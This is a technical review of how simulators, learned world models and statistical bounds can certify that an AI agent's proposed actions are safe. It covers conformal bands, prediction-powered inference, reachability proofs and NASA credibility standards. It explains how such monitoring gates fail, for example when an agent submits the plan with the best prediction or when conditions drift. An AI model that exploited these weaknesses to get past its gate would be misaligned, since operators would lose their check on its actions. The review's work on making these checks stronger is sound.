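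The published numbers support the guarantee less than the collision count does. Sangeerth and colleagues report a 95.95% guarantee for the TurtleBot, but their formula gives about 57% when used with their stated limits on chance variation, so either a printed value or the calculation is wrong. The gap also hardly varied with the situation. Along one axis it was 0.112 plus 0.00081 times the commanded speed, which never exceeds 1. That is about eleven times the 0.01 the robot moves in one step at top speed. The experiment shows that allowing for chance can improve a controller, but not that this gap function is accurate or that a varying gap is better than a constant one.

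The guarantee also applies to the average path, which can be safe even when every individual run is unsafe. If half the runs hit the left wall of a corridor and half hit the right wall, the average path goes down the middle. None of the 1,000 TurtleBot runs crashed in the experiment, but the guarantee did not rule out crashes. A check on an agent's proposed action has to apply to the single run that will take place.

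### Proving safety inside a learned world model

Sampling can miss a rare failure even in a perfectly accurate simulator. Reachability analysis avoids this by starting from a set of initial states and computing, for each step, a region that contains every state the system could reach. If none of these regions contains an unsafe state, every run that starts in the initial set is safe.

Consider a car that brakes for an obstacle. Its distance is between 7.0 and 7.1 metres and its speed between 6.0 and 6.1 metres per second. Suppose the controller's brake command must then lie between 0.7 and 0.8, which slows the car by between 6.7 and 7.6 metres per second every second. After a tenth of a second:

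| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distance (metres) | 7.00 to 7.10 | 6.39 to 6.50 |
| Speed (metres per second) | 6.00 to 6.10 | 5.24 to 5.43 |

The next step repeats the calculation from the new ranges. The speed range is almost twice as wide after one step. After many steps, the ranges may be so wide that they include a collision that could never happen, and the analysis is inconclusive. Splitting the initial set into smaller cells and analysing each one separately reduces this problem but takes more computation.

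Many controllers choose the brake command from a camera image, and no equation gives the image for every distance and speed. Researchers therefore train a world model to generate the image from the state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that produces exactly one image per state. Earlier generators also took a random input with no physical meaning, so the analysis had to cover many images that no camera would take. Without that input, the range of possible safety margins was 1.9 to 69 times narrower across four test systems.

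Geng and colleagues also trained their model to produce images that make the controller take the same action as the original images. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, this cut the average error in the action from 0.248 to 0.018, although the images became slightly less accurate. For checking one particular controller, matching the action is the right priority. But when the researchers gave the action far more weight than the image, the model fitted that controller rather than the camera, so a developer who updates the controller may need to retrain the model.

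They also distinguish two reasons a cell can remain undecided. It may contain both safe and unsafe starting states, and must then be split along the boundary between them. Or all its states may be safe, but the computed ranges are too wide to prove it. In the second case, they split the cell along whichever variable most changes the controller's actions. For a cart that balances a pole, this reduced the undecided share of the initial set from 21.88% to 8.18% in the same computing time.

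Using one image per state makes proofs easier partly because it leaves out real variation, such as changes in lighting. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) restores some of that variation by adding model inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, each with a stated range. The proof covers every combination of values within those ranges, even if the conditions change arbitrarily from one frame to the next, which is more than they usually would on a real road.

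The test divides the possible starting distances and speeds of a braking car into 10,000 cells. For each cell, software first looks for a crash by sampling. If it finds one, it marks the whole cell as unsafe. Otherwise, it tries to prove that no crash can occur by following the possible states forward from the cell. If the result is too loose to prove this, it also works backward from a crash to find the states that could lead to one. If the two sets of states don't overlap, the cell is safe.

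| | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale camera, earlier image generator, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale camera, earlier image generator, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour camera, new world model, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The researchers had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. An operator could compute a map like this in advance. The gate would then only need to look up the cell containing the car's current state, provided the car's estimates of distance and speed are accurate. The map would be valid for only one controller.

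To get the colour result, Akinwande and colleagues also had to change the system under test. The original network for estimating distance uses attention, which verification software handles badly, so they replaced it with a simpler network. In ten hours of computing, they proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network but only 10 with the full-sized attention network. However, the simpler network's average error was 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for the attention network. A developer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate system and one that is easier to prove safe.

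### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proofs of this kind as a general basis for AI safety. The framework needs a world model that describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the world model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up this approach in its Safeguarded AI programme.

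Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that errors in a model carry over to any proof based on it. The braking results are an example. Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the system with the world model in place of the camera, and that no formal result connects the model to the camera it replaces. They trained and tested the model on images from the driving simulator CARLA, so even the camera was simulated. A car in one of the 4,677 cells proved safe could still crash if low sun made the obstacle look farther away than it does in any image the model can generate.

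Supporters can reply that the framework offers a guarantee only relative to its world model. Engineers can also compare an explicit model with measurements and widen it where it is wrong. If the widened model includes everything the real system can do, a proof of safety in the model holds for the real system too. This is a good answer for a system with few variables and measurable errors, such as a car approaching a single obstacle. It is much weaker for an agent that sends emails or changes business processes, because nobody knows how to write a model that includes everything a recipient might do.

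Even for the car, the error must be in a form the proof can use. Akinwande and colleagues report how closely the generated images resemble held-out ones, but no formula converts a similarity score into a limit on the brake command. Similarity may not even be a good guide. Oefinger and colleagues compared two driving world models and found that the one with better images followed the driver's actions less well.

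Geng and colleagues measure a quantity closer to what the proof needs, the error in the brake command itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, this error averages 0.025 in their braking test. If the real car always braked that much less than the model predicts, and the controller never corrected for it, the car would be about 0.4 metres closer to the obstacle than predicted after two seconds. A proof with a margin of more than 0.4 metres would still hold under an error of that size. But 0.025 is an average, and the margin has to cover the largest error, which could come from a few frames in which the controller fails to detect the obstacle.

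## How much can real trials add to a simulator's evidence?

Few operators can establish a worst-case gap that holds for every action. Real trials can more easily support a claim about how often a check or an agent fails, but they are slow and expensive, so several groups have tried to combine a few of them with thousands of simulated trials.

### Real trials alone

The formula that gives the number of trials for a sampled gap also bounds a failure rate. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

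p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

In the smart-home study by Zhan and colleagues, the light settled into the right state in all 240 trials. If the trials were independent, this result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.2%.

The exact binomial interval extends the same idea to cases where some trials fail. If k trials fail, the upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 5%.

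| Failures | Upper bound after 240 trials | Trials needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 2.0% | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 2.6% | About 6,300 |

The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance, because intervals of this kind lose their guarantee if the tester keeps checking the results and stops when they look good (Chen and Weng, 2026, *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*).

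The trials also have to be independent, and repeated trials on one installation are independent only as evidence about that installation. In the first home, completion failed in all 240 trials, so the exact bound puts its failure rate there above 98.8%. That bound was correct for the first home but didn't help predict the results at the two other sites, where completion never failed. A claim about homes in general has to count homes rather than trials. One home without failures gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate across homes, and lowering that bound to 5% requires 59 such homes.

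If trials in the same home are only partly alike, they are worth more than one independent trial per home but fewer than the number run. For example, with 20 trials in each of 12 homes and a correlation of 0.5 between any two trials in the same home, a standard formula divides the 240 trials by 1 + 19 × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 23 independent ones. If none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 12%, instead of the 1.2% that 240 independent trials would give. The tester has to assume a value for the correlation, because it can't be estimated from trials with no failures.

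### Correcting the simulator's average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine a few measured outcomes with many predictions. For a simulator, the method needs N scenarios run only in simulation and n paired trials. If f is the simulated outcome and Y the real one, the estimate is:

(average of f over the N simulated scenarios) + (average of Y − f over the n paired trials)

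For example, a robot succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated scenarios. In 100 paired trials, it succeeds 88 times in simulation and 80 times in reality. The correction is −8 points, so the estimate is 82%. This is higher than the 80% from the real trials alone because the 100 paired scenarios were slightly harder than usual in simulation.

The estimate is unbiased however poor the simulator is. On average, the first part equals the simulator's mean outcome and the second equals the real mean minus the simulator's mean, so they add up to the real mean. SimuHome was uninformative because it passed every trial. Its average for the observable effect is 100% and the correction is −17.5 points, so the estimate is 82.5%. This is the same as the success rate in the real trials, so the simulator neither harmed nor improved the estimate.

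The cancellation requires that the paired and simulated scenarios come from the same distribution and that the simulator was not fitted to the paired trials. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data for fitting and correction makes the errors look smaller than they are and the intervals too narrow. An engineer who tunes a simulator's friction on 60 paired trials therefore needs other trials for the correction. Splitting the trials in half leaves fewer for each use. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) instead rotates the two uses among parts of the data, so that every trial is used for both fitting and correction, but never to correct a model that was fitted to it. It obtains narrower intervals than splitting does.

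### What a real trial is worth

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Its variance, the average squared distance from the true value, is:

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

With unlimited simulation, the first term vanishes. If real and simulated outcomes have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, then Var(Y − f) = 2σ²(1 − ρ). The mean of n real trials alone has a variance of σ²/n, so pairing makes each real trial as informative as 1/(2(1 − ρ)) unpaired ones. At a correlation of 0.5 this ratio is 1, so pairing doesn't help, and at lower correlations it makes the estimate worse.

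*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by multiplying the simulator's outcomes by a weight λ. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. With equal variances and unlimited simulation, the best weight is ρ, and each real trial is then worth 1/(1 − ρ²) trials without the simulator.

| Correlation | Worth of a real trial, full weight | Worth of a real trial, best weight |
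|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 10.3 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The best weight has to be estimated from the paired trials, so the guarantee that it never makes the result worse holds only approximately when there are few trials.

This table uses the correlation between individual outcomes, which is lower than the correlation between success rates that robotics papers usually publish. DreamTrue's episode counts give a correlation of 0.80 between individual outcomes, compared with 0.964 between success rates. For Ctrl-World, the correlations are 0.67 and 0.860. If the reference outcomes had come from a real robot, pairing each real trial with DreamTrue would have made it worth 2.5 real trials, and pairing it with Ctrl-World would have made it worth 1.5.

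Simulators help less when failures are rare. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows how to calculate the gain for pass/fail outcomes from the failure rate and the simulator's two error rates. In the earlier hypothetical batch of 1,000 proposals, 50 would fail and the simulator is right 95.2% of the time, so it is wrong on 48. Because it makes almost as many errors as there are failures, giving its predictions full weight makes each real trial worth only about one trial without the simulator. At the best weight, about one half, each real trial is worth 1.6.

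A bare verdict does not help estimate the false clearance risk. That risk concerns only the actions that the simulator passes, and the verdict is the same for all of them, so it cannot correlate with which ones fail in reality. A more detailed output might help. In the two-link example, passes with a predicted peak of 94% probably fail more often than passes with a predicted peak of 60%, and the correction can use that difference.

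### A robot arm and 120 objects

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to robot policies and called their version SureSim. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. A real arm tried to pick up each object and put it on a plate or in a box, and an engineered simulator ran the same task with its 3D model. More than 2,100 other objects existed only in simulation. Scores ran from 0 for no grasp to 1 for full success.

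SureSim comes in two versions. The uniform version starts from one pool of n + N scenarios, simulates all of them and picks n at random for real trials. Each scenario then gets a corrected score:

- without a real trial: f
- with a real trial: f + ((n + N)/n) × (Y − f)

With 60 real trials in a pool of 760, the error in each real trial is multiplied by 12.7. Each scenario has a 60 in 760 chance of getting a real trial, which cancels the multiplier, so the average of the corrected scores is unbiased. The last step is to compute a single confidence interval for that average.

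The two-stage version computes two intervals and adds them. The real mean is m + e, where m is the simulator's true mean and e is the true mean of Y − f. If m lies between f₁ and f₂, and e lies between R₁ and R₂, then the real mean lies between f₁ + R₁ and f₂ + R₂. If the interval for e is wrong at most 9% of the time and the interval for m at most 1%, the chance that either is wrong is at most 10%, so the combined interval has at least 90% confidence. Most of the allowed error goes to e because the few real trials cause most of the uncertainty.

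Anyone who implements this version should use these formulas, not the printed listing. The listing defines the error as Y − f but then subtracts it, which would be right only for f − Y, the form Angelopoulos and colleagues used. It also swaps the two error allowances. In one experiment, the simulator's average was 0.174 and the average error was +0.058, so the correct estimate is 0.232, close to the real average of 0.246. Because of the sign error, the listing would give 0.116. The signs are correct in the equations in the paper's main text and in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a robot benchmark that adopted the two-stage version.

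Badithela and colleagues tested two policies, one of them under two conditions, with 60 paired trials each time and 90% confidence:

| Policy | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of Y − f | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task (tomato onto plate) | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
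| General policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the first policy, the uniform version narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The two-stage version needed many more simulations to approach the same width. Under the large-sample formula with unlimited simulation, the variances in the first two rows would save 48% and 35% of the real trials. Much of the difference between these savings and the observed narrowing is probably because the interval has to be valid for small samples.

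In the last row, the policy scored 0.98 on average, so there was hardly any variation for the simulator to predict. Safety checks have the same problem, because the agents that operators most want to certify rarely fail.

The savings are averages over 100 random selections of 60 objects from the same 120, so they don't show how much the results would vary with a new collection. The objects that existed only in simulation also came from a different source. In the second experiment, the simulator's average was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the others. The difference may be chance, or the extra objects may be harder, in which case the estimate would be about 5 points too low for objects like the real ones. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. Saving a fifth or a quarter of 60 to 80 real trials would hardly justify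 building a simulator, but it is useful to a team that already has one.

In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Chen, Mahboob and Weng (2026) found that their reproduction of SureSim did worse than 30 real trials alone. They had no official code, did little tuning and used only 20 additional simulations. In the two-stage version, 20 simulations would be too few even with a perfect simulator, because the average of 20 simulated outcomes is less precise than the average of 30 real ones.

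### Bets instead of pairs

Chen and Weng's method needs no paired trials. It tests every possible value of the real success rate by betting against it. For a candidate value μ, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a stake λ before each real trial. After the outcome y (1 for success, 0 for failure), the wealth becomes:

old wealth × (1 + λ(y − μ))

If μ is the true rate, the bets are fair, so a gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting wealth by 20. The method rules out each value of μ for which the wealth reaches 20 times its starting value, and the remaining values form the interval.

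The simulators only set the stakes. For a candidate rate of 50%, a simulator that predicts 75% success leads to a stake of 1. Each success then multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and eight successes in a row rule out the candidate. A simulator that predicts 95% leads to a stake of 1.8, so each success multiplies the wealth by 1.9 and five in a row are enough. The larger stake also loses more if the simulator is wrong, because each failure cuts the wealth to a tenth, compared with a half for the smaller one.

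The bets stay fair whatever sets the stakes, so a bad simulator can waste real trials but can't make the interval falsely narrow. The method can use hundreds of simulators at once and gives more weight to those that have predicted the real results well. Testers can also check the interval after every trial and stop when they like.

Chen and Weng report intervals about 52% narrower on average than those of nine other methods, across simulated data and tests on three kinds of robot. The reduction was 32% with 30 trials or fewer, and 10% with 10 or fewer. The comparison leaves out SureSim, which applies to only one of the tasks.

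Little of this gain can come from accurate simulation. In the two tests that replayed earlier robot trials, the "simulators" were up to 756 invented probability distributions that contained no model of the robot. In a test with a humanoid, three versions of a physics simulator did about as well as the large invented collections, although their intervals narrowed faster at the start. The method seems to be a good way to use real trials, but it is still unclear how much a faithful simulator adds to it.

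### An error band for the next case

All of these methods estimate an average. An operator deciding whether to approve a single repair would rather know how far off the simulator could be on that repair. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, uses the simulator's past errors to put a range around its next prediction.

In the two-link example, an operator has 99 past repairs with a simulated and a real peak for each. The steps are:

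1. For each repair, subtract the simulated peak from the real one.
2. Sort the 99 differences and take the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 9 points.
3. Add 9 points to the prediction for the next repair.

The next repair's difference would bring the list to 100. If nothing distinguishes it from the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the sorted list, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. A predicted peak of 82% then gives an upper bound of 91%, which is below the limit of 95%, so the repair passes. The argument makes no assumption about how the simulator works or how its errors are distributed, and a worse simulator gets a wider band.

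The largest difference among 19 past repairs gives a 95% band, and a 99% band takes 99 repairs. The 95% band needs fewer trials than the 59 that a sampled gap needs for 95%, because its guarantee is weaker. Its 95% is an average over all the sets of 19 repairs the operator might have collected. There is a 14% chance that the operator's particular set gives a band that covers less than 90% of future repairs.

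The 95% also refers to all proposals, not specifically to those that pass. A false clearance can happen only when the real peak is above the band, so at most 5% of all proposals pass and then fail. If the check passes half of the proposals, up to 10% of those that pass could be false clearances, and if it passes a tenth, up to 50% could be.

KnowNo, a 2023 system from Princeton and Google DeepMind, uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. Suppose a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the table. A language model lists possible next actions and gives each a probability. The robot keeps every action whose probability is above a threshold, which the developers calculate from earlier scenarios with known right answers. They can set the threshold so that the right action is among those kept in 95% of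 new scenarios, or in whatever share they choose. The robot carries out the action if only one remains, and asks the person to choose if there are several.

A gate could treat an agent's proposals the same way and abstain when several remain. But KnowNo's guarantee covers whether the robot has understood what the person wants, not the effects of its actions, such as what happens in the microwave.

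### When the next case is different

The argument for the band depends on exchangeability, which means that putting the cases in a different order would not change how likely they are. Random draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. An agent in use can break it in several ways:

- The developer upgrades the agent, and it starts to propose repairs on busy nights.
- A firmware update makes the routers respond differently to the same command.
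- All 99 repairs took place on one pair of links, and the next is on another.
- The agent drafts ten plans and submits the one with the best prediction.

A band that is correct for individual plans can be wrong for the plan the agent selects. If ten plans are equally good and the simulator's errors on them are independent, each error has a 5% chance of exceeding the band, but the error on the plan that looks best exceeds it 40% of the time. To correct for this, the operator can let the agent draft and select plans as usual, record the simulator's error on each selected plan, and calibrate the band on those errors. The operator has to repeat this whenever the agent changes. Samani and Atkeson give similar advice for testing language models, because a measured error rate applies only to inputs like those in the test.

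When the mix of cases changes, the band's failure rate can rise by at most the total variation between the old and new cases. If the old agent proposed 2% of its repairs for busy nights, the new one proposes 10%, and nothing else changes, the total variation is 8 points. A band that failed in 5% of cases will now fail in at most 13%. An operator who expects a shift of no more than 3 points can calibrate the band to 98% coverage and still have at least 95% afterwards.

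Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues showed in 2019 how to do better when the change in the mix of proposals is known, by giving more weight to past trials of the kinds that have become more common. Like off-policy evaluation, this method can't help with actions the old agent never proposed. It also doesn't help after the firmware update, because the same proposal now has a different outcome. In 2023, Barber and colleagues published a more general result that puts a limit on the loss when cases drift over time and allows older trials to count for less. An operator still has to supply a limit on the drift, and past trials can't guarantee that future drift will stay within it.

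### An average, a new case or this action

The guarantees answer different questions, even when they use the same trials:

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Example for the two links |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial interval, prediction-powered inference, betting | The average over a population of scenarios | At most 2% of repairs overload the remaining link |
| Conformal prediction | One new case drawn at random from the same source as the past cases | The next repair has a 95% chance of peaking at 91% or less |
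| Worst-case gap | Every action within its stated conditions | Tonight's repair will peak at 92% or less |

Suppose 2% of proposed repairs fall on busy nights, when the simulator underestimates the peak by 15 percentage points. The first two statements in the table can still both be true. But if tonight is busy and the simulator predicts a peak of 82%, the link will reach 97%. An operator who knows about the large transfer has no reason to treat tonight as a random draw.

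The operator could calibrate a separate band for busy nights, which would need at least 19 paired repairs on such nights. Each narrower group, such as busy nights with a particular router configuration, would also need at least 19 of its own. Tonight's exact combination of traffic, configuration and plan has probably never occurred before, so there are no past trials of it to calibrate on. Any guarantee for it has to assume a limit on how much the simulator's error can differ between tonight and the nights on record.

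## When should a simulator's verdict count as grounds to act?

Someone has to decide whether tonight is similar enough to the recorded nights to act on the simulator's verdict. Engineers start from the rule that a simulator is valid only for a stated use. If a simulator of the two links accurately predicts average hourly loads, the operator can use it to decide when to buy more capacity, but it may still miss the short peaks that determine whether a repair is safe.

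### NASA's rules for using a model

NASA, the US space agency, developed its rules partly in response to the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current version is NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which separates three kinds of use:

- intended use: the purpose for which developers build the model
- permissible use: the purposes NASA allows once the model is finished, given its assumptions and test results
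- proposed use: the specific job that somebody now wants the model to do

Before running the model, the user compares the proposed use with the permissible uses. If it falls outside them, NASA still allows it but requires a warning on the results that states which limit the user exceeded, by how much, and how this could affect the results. Suppose engineers have tested the two-link simulator on nights with planned transfers of up to 40 gigabits per second, and tonight's transfer is 70. An experienced operator who reads the warning might ask for a larger margin or choose another night. No one reads the warning at an automatic gate, so the gate should abstain when it finds the same mismatch.

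NASA also has users rate a model on several scales from 0 to 4, where 0 means insufficient evidence. Two of the scales show how testing a model differs from using it appropriately:

| Level | Validation: what the model has matched | Use: how the proposed job compares with earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the concept is sound for the problem | Right type of model and purpose, but a first use or very different from earlier ones |
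| 2 | Measurements from a similar system, for some important outputs | Within the limits in which the model runs, moderately different |
| 3 | The real system in a representative environment, for all important outputs | Within the range where engineers have checked the calculations, slightly different |
| 4 | The real system in its operating environment, over its full range and for all outputs | Within the range where the model has matched reality, nearly identical |

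A simulator that has matched measured loads on every kind of night could score 4 for validation but only 1 for use the first time an agent uses it to check a new kind of routing change. NASA advises against combining the scales because an average would hide this difference.

NASA lets each project decide which level is high enough, and the project reports any shortfall to the person making the decision. NASA suggests judging the stakes by rating how bad a wrong decision would be and how much the decision depends on the model. The decision depends most on the model when there are no data from the real system or a similar one, and no other model. This is often the case when a gate checks an agent's proposal, because the simulator may be the only source of information about what the action would do.

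NASA's (2026) handbook on applying the standard recommends the same kind of assessment when the simulator is an AI model. Engineers should test the model on data independent of its training data, and the training data should include abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. They should also check that the training data aren't so clean that the model fails on noisy real inputs. NASA warns that an assessment may be impossible when the training data are secret, as they often are even for models whose weights are public. An operator who uses a commercial language model to predict the next screen can measure its errors, but may not be able to find out whether the test cases were in its training data.

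### Simulated evidence for vehicle approval

Regulators face a similar question when a car manufacturer offers simulated journeys as evidence of safety. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of automated driving systems for fully automated vehicles. One annex sets out principles for assessing the credibility of "virtual toolchains", the simulation tools with which manufacturers test these systems, and requires manufacturers to report specified data from vehicles in use. Approval authorities can therefore accept simulated evidence before approval and compare it with experience afterwards. In March 2026, the European Commission (2026) amended this annex, including its rules on manufacturers' safety management.

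A UN regulation on driver assistance systems, which leave a person responsible for the car, also contains principles for assessing virtual toolchains, alongside specifications for physical tests. For automated driving, UNECE's *ADS* (2024), a draft from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, proposed turning existing safety guidelines into provisions on the credibility of virtual tests.

These rules help an authority decide whether a driving system is safe enough over many scenarios, not whether a car should make a particular turn now.

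### A ladder for world models

Oefinger and colleagues argue that established procedures for assessing simulators assume an engineered simulator, whose parts engineers can compare with physics or recorded data. (NASA's guidance on AI models is a partial exception, though it doesn't deal specifically with how a simulated world responds to an agent's actions.) They propose five levels of evidence for video world models, which they call an admissibility ladder:

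| Level | What the developer claims | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The video looks realistic | Scores for image quality and smooth motion |
| L1: action-robust | Different actions lead to different outcomes | Simulated outcomes that vary systematically with the command |
| L2: envelope-declared | The responses are valid within stated conditions and for a stated length of time | A declared range of training conditions, a limit on drift, and a way to detect and refuse unfamiliar inputs |
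| L3: failure-attributable | Engineers can tell whether a failure came from the simulator or from the policy | Known signs of failure outside the range, and a method for assigning the cause |
| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Success in simulation predicts success in reality within the range | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

A model must satisfy each level before it can qualify for the next. Verdicts from a model at L0 or L1 shouldn't be relied on. At L3, a verdict from outside the declared range still doesn't count, but engineers can see what went wrong.

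L2 contains the refusal rule that a gate needs most. Oefinger and colleagues suggest detecting unfamiliar inputs by conformal prediction or by disagreement within an ensemble, but disagreement can be small when all the models learned from the same incomplete data. L4 is weaker than its name suggests, because a correlation can be perfect even when many of the actions that pass in the simulator fail in reality. For a gate, developers would also have to count how often that happens.

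### Better images, worse driving

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), two world models that generate driving video from a starting scene and a commanded path. They used 400 clips, split equally among eight kinds of manoeuvre. A separate trained model then estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from each generated video.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
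| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| The same, with more weight on motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Difference from realistic driving paths (lower is better) | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| Manoeuvre matches the command | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Final position within 3 m of the commanded one | 8% | 28% |
| Longest prediction with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

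Vista produced the more realistic video, but Epona followed commands better on every measure. A developer who chose by image quality would have picked the worse simulator for testing a driving policy. Both models had trouble with starting and stopping, which matter a great deal when testing whether a car avoids a collision.

Both models qualify for L1 because they beat random choice among eight manoeuvres, but that is a low standard, since random choice would be right only 12.5% of the time. Two thirds of Vista's videos appear to show a manoeuvre other than the commanded one, so a pass from Vista would often apply to the wrong action.

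The time limits in the last row are also generous. Oefinger and colleagues chose 1.8 metres because it is half the width of a US traffic lane, but they averaged the error over the whole prediction as well as over all the clips. The average error grew roughly in proportion to time, so the error at the end of a prediction is about twice the average. By this calculation, the car would typically be about 3.4 metres from its commanded position, almost a full lane width, after 1.6 seconds in Vista and 3.2 seconds in Epona.

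One pair of models can show that image quality and action-following don't always go together, but not how often they differ. The models also differ in design, size and training data, so the cause is unknown. Vista's videos came from an earlier benchmark, while Oefinger and colleagues generated Epona's themselves. On real footage, the model that estimated the paths was off by 0.77 metres on average, much less than the gap between Vista and Epona. The researchers compared the generated paths only with the commands, not with how a real car would have moved, so the evidence needed for L2 is missing for both models.

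Oefinger and colleagues present the ladder as a first proposal. They have not yet tested whether the levels are in the right order, overlap, or are sufficient together. General methods for declaring a range and detecting inputs outside it do not exist yet, and the real failure data needed for L3 are scarce. The order looks doubtful in some cases. For example, a world model might rank policies correctly on real robots but fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. There would then be evidence for L4 but not for L2, so the correct ranking would not count towards the model's level on the ladder.

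### Accredit, rank or measure

The case for accrediting a simulator first is that its verdict looks the same whether or not the simulator is extrapolating. On a busy night, a learned model of the two links will still produce a precise-looking 82%. Unless someone has established where the model is valid and made it refuse cases outside that range, neither the agent nor the operator has any warning. A good record on earlier proposals doesn't solve this, because an agent may propose something new. In practice, though, if accreditation requires L2 and L3 evidence that nobody yet knows how to collect, developers will either wait indefinitely or ignore the requirement.

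Others would accept a simulator if it ranks policies correctly, and research on WorldGym cited by Oefinger and colleagues suggests a world model can. If a developer only wants to know which of ten robot policies to improve, requiring proof that the simulator gets each grasp right would waste real trials. This argument follows from the rule about stated uses, but the same rule limits it, because evidence that a simulator ranks policies correctly doesn't justify using it to clear a single action.

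Zhan and colleagues trust live measurement. Two simulators agreed on every lamp that both could evaluate, and only the camera showed that some of those lamps were still lit. On this view, simulation filters out obviously bad proposals with little effort, but the authority to act comes from measured outcomes. However, live measurement is least available where it is most needed. Zhan and colleagues tested lamps because nobody can rehearse a false clearance on a real burner. Similarly, NASA depends on models more than other industries do because it builds one-of-a-kind spacecraft and can fly few tests.

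For a gate that clears individual actions, the measurement view has the best evidence, but it needs the accreditation view's refusal rule, because a false clearance risk measured on quiet nights is useful only if that rule stops the gate from applying it to busy ones. Where live trials would be too dangerous, the simulator can still reject proposals, but a person should review any action it passes, knowing that no measurements support the pass.

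### A decision procedure

These results suggest a procedure that an operator can set up before the agent proposes anything.

1. Fix the property and the moment and place of measurement. For the two links, this could be "the remaining link stays at or below 95% in every one-minute average from 02:00 to 04:00, as measured at the router". A looser property, such as "the light goes off" in the smart-home trials, would leave open whether the lamp has to be dark immediately or only once it has settled.
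2. Declare the conditions under which the simulator has matched the live system. They include the equipment, its software versions, the range of traffic, the kinds of action and the length of the prediction. The agent's own version also belongs on the list.
3. Refuse to give a verdict outside those conditions. A missing input should count as outside, because a list of planned transfers that failed to load looks just like a night without transfers.
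4. Run the simulation, add the measured margin for error, and test whether the simulator responds correctly to the kind of change proposed.
5. Decide whether a pass is good enough to act on.

Zhan and colleagues use three outcomes for the last step. They clear when measurements support the simulator's passes, abstain when the evidence is missing or unreliable, and escalate when passes have failed in the live system. Here is how that could work for the two links, with the 9-point band from the 99 past repairs:

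| Situation | Upper bound on the peak | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet night, predicted peak of 82% | 91% | Clear |
| Quiet night, predicted peak of 88% | 97% | Abstain, because the link may overload |
| Large transfer planned | None, because the band doesn't apply | Abstain without relying on the simulator |
| Quiet night, predicted peak of 82%, but two recent repairs passed and then overloaded the link | 91%, but no longer reliable | Escalate |

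If the gate abstains, it makes no change to the network. The agent may then propose another night, up to a set number of attempts, or ask a person. An escalation should stop automatic clearance for all repairs of this kind until engineers find the cause.

A program can easily check explicit conditions such as a software version, but changes to the agent are often overlooked and can alter which actions reach the live system. Zhan and colleagues replaced the language model and serving software behind one of their agents and left the rest unchanged. The agent then issued the expected action in 100% of simulated trials, up from 88% or less.

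### How much risk is tolerable?

The tolerable false clearance risk depends on what a mistake costs compared with the cost of preventing it. Suppose a person can review each pass for a cost c and would catch every false clearance. Without review, the average cost per pass is the false clearance risk r times the expected harm D of a false clearance. Skipping the review is worthwhile if rD is less than c, so:

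Highest tolerable risk = c / D

The expected harm depends on how reliably the operator can undo the action. Suppose a review costs $50, an overload that lasts until morning costs $100,000, and one that an automatic rollback ends within a minute costs $1,000. If rollback works 95% of the time:

D = 0.95 × $1,000 + 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,950

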